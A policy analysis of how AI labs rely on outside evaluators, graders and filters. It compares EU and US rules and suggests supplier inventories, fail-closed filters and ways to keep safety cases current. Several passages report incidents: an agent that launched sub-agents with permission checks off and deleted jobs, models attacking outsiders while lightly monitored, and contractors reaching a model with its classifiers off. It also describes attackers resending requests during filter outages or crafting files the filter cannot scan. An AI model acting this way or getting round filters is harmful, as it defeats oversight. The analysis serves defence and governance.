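The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) allows a lab to go ahead with a model only if the lab has determined that the risks are acceptable. A lab that loses its testing contractor still has to make that determination, using whatever evidence it can get elsewhere.

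The Code also requires tests by qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least about as safe as an existing one. A lab is also exempt if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This second exception doesn't mention an evaluator who drops out halfway or whose tests turn out to be faulty, and a lab that had never looked beyond one contractor would have a weak case for applying it in those situations.

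Some current arrangements might not count as independent testing. The Code requires an independent evaluator to have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the lab, which could rule out a contractor that earns most of its income from one customer. It also treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, including design and analysis. Irregular usually takes two or three days, though it has often built the scenarios beforehand.

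After release, labs must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Labs may not retaliate against evaluators over their findings, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. This duty is part of post-market monitoring, which ends when the lab retires the model.

The rules on records are the strongest of the three texts. Evaluations must be reproducible, which a lab can show in several ways, including by using publicly available APIs. That is a weak guarantee, because Perspective was a publicly available API. The lab's report to the EU's AI Office must explain how it ran and scored each test and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Five runs drawn at random from the 141,006 that Anthropic first searched for break-ins would have had about a one in 4,700 chance of including one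 of the six bad runs. Labs must also submit any run that materially affects their understanding of a risk, but they can only submit runs they have noticed.

A lab must keep a detailed description of its evaluations for ten years after release, but it doesn't have to keep the grader, the test environment or the model. It could therefore have complete records of a test that nobody can run again.

The clause on changes comes closest to covering a failed supplier. The report must list the foreseeable conditions under which the lab's justification for release would no longer hold. The lab must update the report if one of these conditions occurs or if something materially undermines the validity of the tests. Discovering that a supposedly offline test network was online would probably require an update. The deadline is only "a reasonable amount of time", except that the lab must finish the update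 before it releases a deliberate change to the model.

Serious incidents have firmer reporting deadlines, which range from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Each deadline runs from when the lab learns that its model was involved, and the Code doesn't oblige a contractor to tell the lab. If nobody discovered a January break-in until summer, the lab would not have missed the deadline in the meantime.

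The Code's security rules require labs to check the backgrounds of contractors who might get access to unreleased weights, and to keep a registry of every device and location where those weights are stored. The Code does not require a similar registry for graders or test environments, nor does it require specific contract terms or exit plans for suppliers.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

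California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York amended its act in March to bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws' scopes as identical apart from a few qualifiers. Both laws cover only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, so a model that took less falls outside them, however capable it is. Most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

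AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and a report at each release must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same wording. Neither law requires a lab to use an outside evaluator, so a lab could lawfully report that it used none.

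Whether a lab breaks the law when a contractor becomes unavailable therefore depends on how the lab worded its framework. If the framework promises outside cyber tests before every major release and the contractor shuts down, a lab that releases the model anyway has broken the law in both states. If the framework says only that the lab may seek outside tests, the lab has not broken either law. The lab could also rewrite the promise, since both laws let it change the framework and give it 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

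The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million, according to BillTrack50 (2025), while New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Blaming the supplier could give a lab only a partial defense. Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A lab that relied on its contractor's assurance and wrongly reported that a test network was isolated might be protected, unless a court thought it should have checked. The exemption does not cover breaking the framework. The RAISE Act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. On a plain reading, this concerns who caused the harm, and the developer would still have to answer for breaking its commitment.

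Neither law requires labs to keep test records that would let someone repeat a test. The only retention rule is that a developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. An earlier New York text, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have made developers record tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, and keep the records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. New York repealed that text when it adopted the amendments. In California, a July 2025 draft would have made developers disclose how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments, and would have barred contracts that stop risk-assessment suppliers from warning the authorities, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The enacted whistleblower rules protect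 a "covered employee", and the definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* doesn't mention outside contractors.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it in California, and within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened in New York. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition of an incident is narrow, and most of it requires death, injury or a catastrophe that harms more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. The known break-ins from Irregular's environments probably wouldn't qualify. New York's original bill might have covered the break-ins, because it also counted a "critical failure" of technical or administrative controls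 if it gave evidence of increased risk.

Neither law counts evaluation as deployment, so a lab doesn't have to publish a release report when it gives a contractor an unreleased model to test with its filters off. New York will require large developers to name their main owners, but not their suppliers, in a statement filed every two years.

| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | Describe approach and report involvement | Describe approach and report involvement |
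| Repeatable test records | Reproducible tests, with samples for the AI Office | No rule | No rule |
| Retention | 10 years for descriptions of tests, 5 for incident records | 5 years for redacted material | 5 years for redacted material |
| Changes | Update the risk report if its reasoning is undermined | Publish framework changes within 30 days | Publish framework changes within 30 days |
| Incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
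| Failed supplier | Covers only a failed search for an evaluator | No rule | No rule, but the lab may blame others for harm |

New York may be the most likely place to start requiring AI labs to manage the security risks of their outside service providers. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act. The department already requires the banks and insurers it regulates to manage such risks. It is unclear whether its new powers allow similar rules for AI labs.

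### How EU finance law treats suppliers

Banks run payments and customer records on other companies' machines, and the EU regulates that dependence through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Under Article 28, a financial company that uses outside technology services remains fully responsible, at all times, for meeting its legal obligations.

1. **A register.** Each company lists all its contracts for technology services and marks those that support critical or important functions. Supervisors can ask for the whole register.
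2. **Contract terms.** Every contract must describe the service, where the supplier provides it, and how the customer gets its data back. For critical functions, the contract must also include performance targets, audit and inspection rights, and a duty to report developments that could seriously affect the service.
3. **Exit plans.** For critical functions, the company needs a documented and tested plan for leaving the supplier, and the contract must provide a transition period during which the service continues.
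4. **Direct oversight.** EU authorities designate some suppliers as critical to the financial system, taking into account how many institutions rely on them and how hard they are to replace. A lead overseer can investigate these suppliers, inspect their premises and issue recommendations. It can fine a supplier that refuses to cooperate with its inquiries up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months.

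The authorities published their first list of critical suppliers, 19 in all, in November 2025. It included the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which host Claude. But the overseers look at risks to banks and have no mandate to check whether AWS catches people who misuse an AI model.

### What would carry over to AI labs

The register would be the easiest part to carry over. A lab's entry for Irregular might record that the company runs cyber evaluations, that release decisions rely on them, whose machines the company uses, how long it would take to find a replacement, and when someone last checked the network. If each lab had filed such a register with the same regulator, the regulator could have seen, before anything went wrong, that several labs relied on one small company. The labs could keep their registers confidential from the public and each other.

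The rule on responsibility and tested exit plans would also work well for AI labs. A sentence like the one in Article 28 would stop a lab from arguing that a contractor's mistake excused it, without burdening the contractor.

DORA's performance targets would need more work to adapt to AI. The Act is largely about keeping services running securely, and a bank usually notices when payments stop. But a faulty grader or test environment can be always available and still return wrong scores. An AI version would need targets for validity, such as a minimum success rate on planted test cases with known answers.

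Parts of DORA would do harm if regulators applied them unchanged to AI labs. A bank is supposed to control its suppliers closely, but a lab with the same inspection and termination rights over METR could use them to pressure a critical reviewer. Contractors that run tests for a lab therefore need different rules from evaluators that judge it. DORA also does not protect a supplier's access to its customer, the protection that outside evaluators most need.

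Direct oversight would be the hardest part to transfer because it depends on experienced supervisors and on suppliers large enough to handle inspections. It could make sense for the cloud hosts, but for a company of Irregular's size, checking how the lab uses the company would probably achieve more.

### Contract terms and the cases they would have changed

Labs don't have to wait for a law to use these terms, though they would need to get suppliers to agree.

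**Notice of change** requires a supplier to warn customers before it alters a service and to identify the new version. If Jigsaw had owed the people who ran HELM such notice, they could have rescored their saved outputs each time Jigsaw retrained Perspective to keep their rankings consistent. However, Perspective was free, and its users had little leverage.

Audit rights would help Anthropic check the review of Fable traffic that AWS now does on Bedrock. AWS doesn't share customers' prompts with Anthropic, so the contract could let an independent auditor examine a sample of cases at AWS and report how often reviewers missed misuse, without including customers' content. DORA similarly lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance where an audit would affect other clients' rights. Anthropic's contract with AWS isn't public, so it may already include such a right.

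An incident-notice clause with a 24-hour deadline would have saved only a day, because Irregular warned OpenAI two days after learning of the break-ins. It could not have shortened the months in which neither company knew about them. A better clause would also require the supplier to search its records for the same fault and tell every affected customer the result.

**Continued service during exit** keeps the old service running while the customer moves to a new one. Evaluators who use GPT-4.1 as a judge got only about three months' notice of its shutdown. A contract could have guaranteed them twelve months' notice and a remedy if OpenAI gave less. OpenAI's published policy may not provide such a remedy.

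In **escrow**, a neutral third party holds a copy of the software and releases it under agreed conditions, such as closure or bankruptcy. Escrow could have saved GPT-judge, which stopped working when OpenAI shut down its base model, GPT-3. The escrow agent would have needed GPT-3's weights as well as the fine-tuned version, and OpenAI almost certainly would not have handed over a commercial product to support an academic benchmark. It might have accepted a narrower deal in which the agent ran the judge on request and never released the weights. Escrow suits small graders much better than frontier models, because each extra copy of a frontier model's weights increases the risk of theft.

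### Whether stricter duties would drive out small evaluators

Compliance costs don't shrink in proportion to company size. Suppose new security and audit rules cost any evaluator $300,000 a year. That is 1% of revenue for a consultancy with $30 million in sales and 20% for a specialist with $1.5 million. The specialist might close or sell to a larger firm, and labs would then depend on even fewer suppliers. A July 2025 draft of California's law delayed compulsory audits until 2030 to give what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called a "nascent industry" time to grow, and the final law dropped the audits.

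One reply is that the lab can take on most of these duties, such as keeping a register, writing an exit plan and accepting responsibility for failures, at almost no cost to the evaluator. The expensive requirements, such as live monitoring and hardened test networks, could apply only to evaluators who run unreleased models with their safeguards off. An evaluator who can't afford to contain such a model probably shouldn't run it. Regulators could also let several labs share one audit of a contractor, as EU rules allow banks to do.

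Anthropic now sets conditions for partners that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, so small evaluators already face rules of this kind. If every lab writes its own version, an evaluator with four customers has to satisfy four sets of rules. Complying with a common legal standard could cost it less.

The reply is less convincing about how labs would respond. A lab that is fully responsible for its contractors' mistakes has a reason to prefer large, insured firms, or to run the tests itself and lose the outside view. It could instead cover a small evaluator's compliance costs, but that would make the evaluator more financially dependent on the lab, and the EU Code forbids such dependence for independent evaluators. Public money or a levy on all large developers would avoid this problem. New York already plans to charge large developers for administering the RAISE Act,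 and a state could fund evaluators' security in the same way.

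## Planning for the loss of a supplier

Neither the EU's Code nor the two American laws require an AI lab to list the suppliers its safety promises depend on. A lab can still make such a list, and an outside reviewer can ask for it or assemble part of it from public documents.

### An inventory that starts from the promise

A safety inventory should start from the lab's promises, because a list of technology contracts like the ones EU banks keep would leave out free tools such as Perspective API and everything the lab runs itself. Each row in this worked example gives a promise, the control used to meet it, the supplier, the fallback, and the events that should prompt a review of the safety claim. The suppliers are real, but the fallbacks and review events are suggestions, not any lab's published plan.

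| Promise | Control | Supplier | Fallback | Reopen the claim if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous cyber capability before release | Capture-the-flag challenges in a closed network | Irregular | The lab's own tests, with stricter safeguards until outside tests resume | Anyone finds a fault in the network, or the lab changes the model after the test |
| Block help with biological weapons | Classifiers that check requests and answers | The lab, using AWS's machines on Bedrock | Refuse requests wherever the filter is not working | The lab retrains the classifier, exempts some users or opens a new way to reach the model |
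| Report how often a model gives harmful answers | GPT-4.1 as the judge model | OpenAI | A saved open-weight grader, already compared with GPT-4.1 on the same answers | GPT-4.1 shuts down, due on 14 January 2027, or scores on a control set move |

A table of safety commitments and the suppliers they depend on should cite the policy version for each commitment, such as version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, because the next version may word it differently. To identify the suppliers, someone can follow one test from start to finish and note every company whose machines, software or accounts it uses. A fallback counts only if the lab has tried it, for example by switching off the usual grader for a day.

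A reviewer without inside access could fill in much of the third row from OpenAI's deprecation page and the evaluator's methods section, then ask the lab about any blanks.

### The conversations that Anthropic's filters missed

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked one route to its models, the human feedback platforms where people talk to models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers Anthropic uses to block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon did not run on these platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

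The cause was Anthropic's own configuration, not a supplier's failure. A flag meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received a record of what the classifiers would have caught. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even an attacker with limited resources.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered all of the company's models, including those it used only internally. It rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and listed the classifiers and manual vetting of anyone exempt from them among the protections. But Anthropic had not counted the feedback platforms as a place where someone could misuse a model, so tens of thousands of people were exempt in practice without that vetting. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of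 the February risk to low.

Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could look for misuse afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. They also read 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, a rather small sample. Anthropic says an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at a vendor, and such a person's questions would have looked normal among those transcripts.

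Anthropic thinks the gap very probably did not raise real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short, but it also concluded that other, similar problems are now more likely to exist. The blogger thezvi shares that worry in *Anthropic Risk Report* and notes that such mistakes tend to last a long time. If someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, thezvi would think there was a good chance they had bypassed them without needing a jailbreak.

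The lab's inventory needs an entry for each route to the model, including its own API, cloud hosts, staff tools, contractors' platforms and test environments. A single entry for "biological classifiers" would have missed the problem too. The lab can look for missing routes by comparing the number of requests the model answered with the number the filter checked. The feedback platforms handled about 400,000 exchanges a day, enough to stand out in that comparison.

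A lab can also send a test prompt through every route each day and raise an alarm unless the filter both blocks and logs it. Testing the log matters because a broken log shows no flags, which can be mistaken for a lack of dangerous requests. Red-teamers were asking about dangerous biology on these platforms, so a complete absence of flags should have seemed odd.

Some access routes open by accident. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic closed the route the day it found out. It explained after the break-ins that it is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

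### How failures combine

An inventory may show that one promise needs several services at once. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a safety check needs a model API, a test network, a grader, a log store and a login service, each available 99.5% of the time. If they fail independently, all five work together

0.995⁵ ≈ 97.5%

of the time. The check is unavailable for about nine days a year, though no single service is down for as long as two. If each service had an equally reliable backup that failed independently, the nine days would shrink to about an hour.

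The services might all run on the same cloud and fail together. Total downtime could then be closer to two days than nine, so sharing a supplier can make a check more available. But two evaluators that share a supplier are more likely to miss the same hazard.

Suppose, again for illustration, that two evaluators each miss a dangerous ability 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. Now suppose they use the same test environment, and in one case in ten it hides the ability from both of them. For each evaluator's overall miss rate to stay at 20%, each must miss about 11.1% of the other cases. They both miss the ability with probability

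0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111² ≈ 11%

Adding a third evaluator that uses the same environment would lower the chance that all three miss it only to about 10%, compared with 0.8% for three fully independent evaluators.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations. Having several groups protects against one of them being careless or leaving, but if they all rely on the same internal logs, a gap in those logs misleads all of them. For example, three groups reading the classifier logs from the feedback platforms would all have found nothing. At least one group should work from raw transcripts or bring its own test environment.

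### Stopping or continuing when a filter is down

Someone has to decide in advance what happens when a filter doesn't respond. The system can refuse the request (failing closed) or let it through unchecked (failing open).

Google's Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and answers, fails open when customers use it with Gemini models on Google's Agent Platform. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that the platform skips the check if Model Armor is temporarily unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. Google Cloud warns that unscreened prompts or answers can occasionally get through. Some setup mistakes do make a request fail, such as using a filter template that doesn't exist in the region that handles the request.

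LiteLLM, software that passes requests to many companies' models, does the opposite with the same filter. LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor* shows that requests fail by default when the filter has an error, though customers can change this. Two businesses could therefore both say that Model Armor protects them, but during the same outage one would stop answering requests while the other kept answering without the filter.

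Microsoft advises developers who use OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud to check that the filter's result doesn't contain an error. A developer who skips this step could assume the filter found no problem when it had actually failed to run.

Failing open makes sense for most ordinary products. A shop's chatbot would otherwise stop working whenever the filter went down, and nearly all of its customers' questions are harmless. A filter that is down 0.5% of the time is off for about 44 hours a year, and few people would happen to ask for something dangerous in those hours. But an attacker can keep resending the same request until the filter is down.

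Attackers may also be able to cause the failure. For instance, Model Armor cannot scan attachments larger than about 4 MB. LiteLLM blocks these by default, but its looser settings let through some files that the filter can't read. An attacker who knew this could try to make a file that the model could read but the filter couldn't.

For a model that might help with biological weapons, a lab should probably fail closed, refusing requests when the filter is unavailable, because a single unfiltered conversation could contribute to something much worse than customers losing some time. To reduce the disruption, the lab could send requests to a weaker model until the filter returns. Failing closed also exposes mistakes. If Anthropic's feedback platforms had refused every request that no filter had checked, thousands of workers would have complained on the first day instead of carrying on for eleven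 months.

Reviewers should also ask what a working filter does when it finds a violation. By default, project-wide Model Armor settings on Google's platform record violations without blocking them. The integration doesn't screen PDFs or other uploaded documents.

### What each remedy covers

| Remedy | Main cost | Failure it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local copies of tools | Hardware and someone to maintain them | The supplier closes or changes the tool | Mistakes already in the copy, and tools that need a hosted model |
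| Saved transcripts | Storage, and the risk of leaks | A fault that someone discovers months later | Anything the lab didn't record, and questions that need new prompts |
| A second supplier | Fees, and a second outsider with access to the model | One supplier closes, refuses or makes a mistake | Faults that both suppliers share |
| Overlap when a grader changes | Running two graders for a few weeks and labelling a sample by hand | A change that the supplier announces | A change that nobody announces |
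| Expiry dates on safety claims | Repeating tests on schedule | A change that nobody notices | A fault that is still there in the repeat test |

Saving transcripts probably gives the most benefit for the effort. A separate incident at Anthropic shows what can happen without them. An employee whose AI use the company didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, recounts that people discovered the incident only because of the deletion. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

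Somebody still has to read the transcripts. According to the same post, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all happened in a category of traffic of which its monitor checked only 0.2%. Random sampling at that rate would have had about a 1.4% chance of catching at least one of the seven runs in which its models attacked outsiders. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

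Local copies of small graders and test software are easy to keep. Copies of a large closed model are much harder to arrange, because outsiders depend on its developer to preserve the weights and let them run tests. Where a copy is impossible, the best alternative is a contract that covers notice and continued service.

Overlap periods matter even when a supplier improves its product. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* record a 30 January 2026 upgrade to the jailbreak filter in Mumbai and Singapore, meant to improve accuracy and reduce false alarms. As with a new judge model, customers there needed to run both versions on the same traffic to interpret a change in the number of alerts.

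After releasing Fable 5, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier to block fewer harmless questions. It checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content. That is the right kind of check, but a safety claim needs to include the share of dangerous prompts that each version blocked.

A second supplier costs the most and can create new problems. Kong, which sells software that manages traffic to AI models, offers a plugin that runs Google's Model Armor. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* warns that the plugin can conflict with Google's project-wide Model Armor settings and recommends turning those settings off. The plugin checks only traffic that passes through Kong's software, so a company that followed this advice could lose protection on all its other traffic, much as Anthropic did on its feedback platforms.

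A lab with limited money should probably start with complete logs and daily test prompts, then keep copies of its graders. It can pay for a second supplier only for the tests that decide whether a model is safe to release.

### Updating a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that developers typically prepare a safety case, which combines their safety claims into one argument, before a major decision. The method is common in nuclear power and aviation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument about deploying a system in a given context, and the UK's AISI likewise ties it to a particular training or deployment context. A safety case can therefore stop holding when the context changes, even if the model stays the same.

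*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the simpler rule usually applied to individual tests, under which an evaluation stays valid until the next model update and must then be repeated. As the title suggests, this rule fails for systems that keep learning from their users. It also requires no new test after a new filter, a retrained grader or a different host is introduced, since none of these changes the model.

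The inventory can supply the missing triggers:

1. The lab links each claim in the safety case to the inventory rows that support it.
2. When a reopening event happens, it marks those claims as unsupported.
3. It decides whether the remaining evidence is enough.
4. If it isn't, the lab applies stricter safeguards until it has repeated the test.

Anthropic's February rating relied on the classifiers and on the vetting of people exempt from them. The gap on the feedback platforms undermined both. The gap ended in April, but Anthropic didn't publish the corrected rating until 14 August. A lab that followed these steps would mark the rating as under review as soon as it found the gap, and could publish a corrected rating later.

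Outside reviewers can do the same. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the automated research section in Anthropic's February report, one covering the text it had received and the other covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR promised another update if the final text changed in a way that affected its opinion. This ties its opinion to a specific document, though readers wouldn't learn from it if the systems described in the document changed.

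Putting expiry dates on assurances means they get rechecked even when nobody reports a change. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare how quickly different kinds of assurance go out of date in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Model tests go out of date fastest because jailbreaks and models keep changing. Checks on logging and access last longer, and reviews of who makes decisions last longest. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would be up to three releases behind.

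A lab might therefore treat a jailbreak test as expired after three months and a review of its release process as expired after a year. Logging and access systems need more care than this ranking suggests. They change slowly, but their faults can also last a long time, and Anthropic's filters were off for eleven months. For these systems, daily test prompts would be more useful than a longer expiry date. Where a provider offers attestation, it could also help, because a change in the attestation report could prompt the lab to recheck a claim before it expires.

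If dozens of claims lapse every month, busy staff may renew them without repeating the tests. A lab would do better to set expiry dates only for claims that a release depends on, and to require a new test result for each renewal.

### The cost of bringing everything in-house

A lab could avoid many supplier failures by running all of its own tests and tools, but it would then be judging its own work. Gomez and colleagues find that in-house audit exposes less secret information than outsourcing but raises more concerns about independence. They favour having an internal head of audit who reports to the board and brings in outside specialists. They base this on auditing standards and earlier research, not on a trial at an AI lab.

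Outsiders have found problems that Anthropic's staff had missed. Over three weeks in February and March 2026, a METR employee tried to get past the company's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The tip about the stolen API key also came from outside the company.

Anthropic has also tried a much cheaper reviewer, Claude Mythos 5. It gave the model access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked whether the draft of the August report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. According to the model's review, the section on misalignment was candid overall, but part of it was more reassuring than the full record supported, and Anthropic could have published an outline of an incident that it had redacted completely. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and printed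 them, but ran out of time to address some of them in more detail.

The exercise was worth doing, since few outsiders get to see that much. But Anthropic trained the reviewer, chose its instructions and decided what to do with its findings. If Claude models share a blind spot, a Claude reviewer may have it too, as with the two evaluators who used the same faulty environment.

A lab's safety testing loses little independence if the lab stores its own transcripts, keeps copies of graders or owns the test machines, as long as outsiders can inspect the settings and rerun a sample. It loses much more if the lab also takes over judging whether the results show that a model is safe to release. A lab that brings a contractor's test network in-house could keep the contractor on to write the scenarios and interpret the scores.
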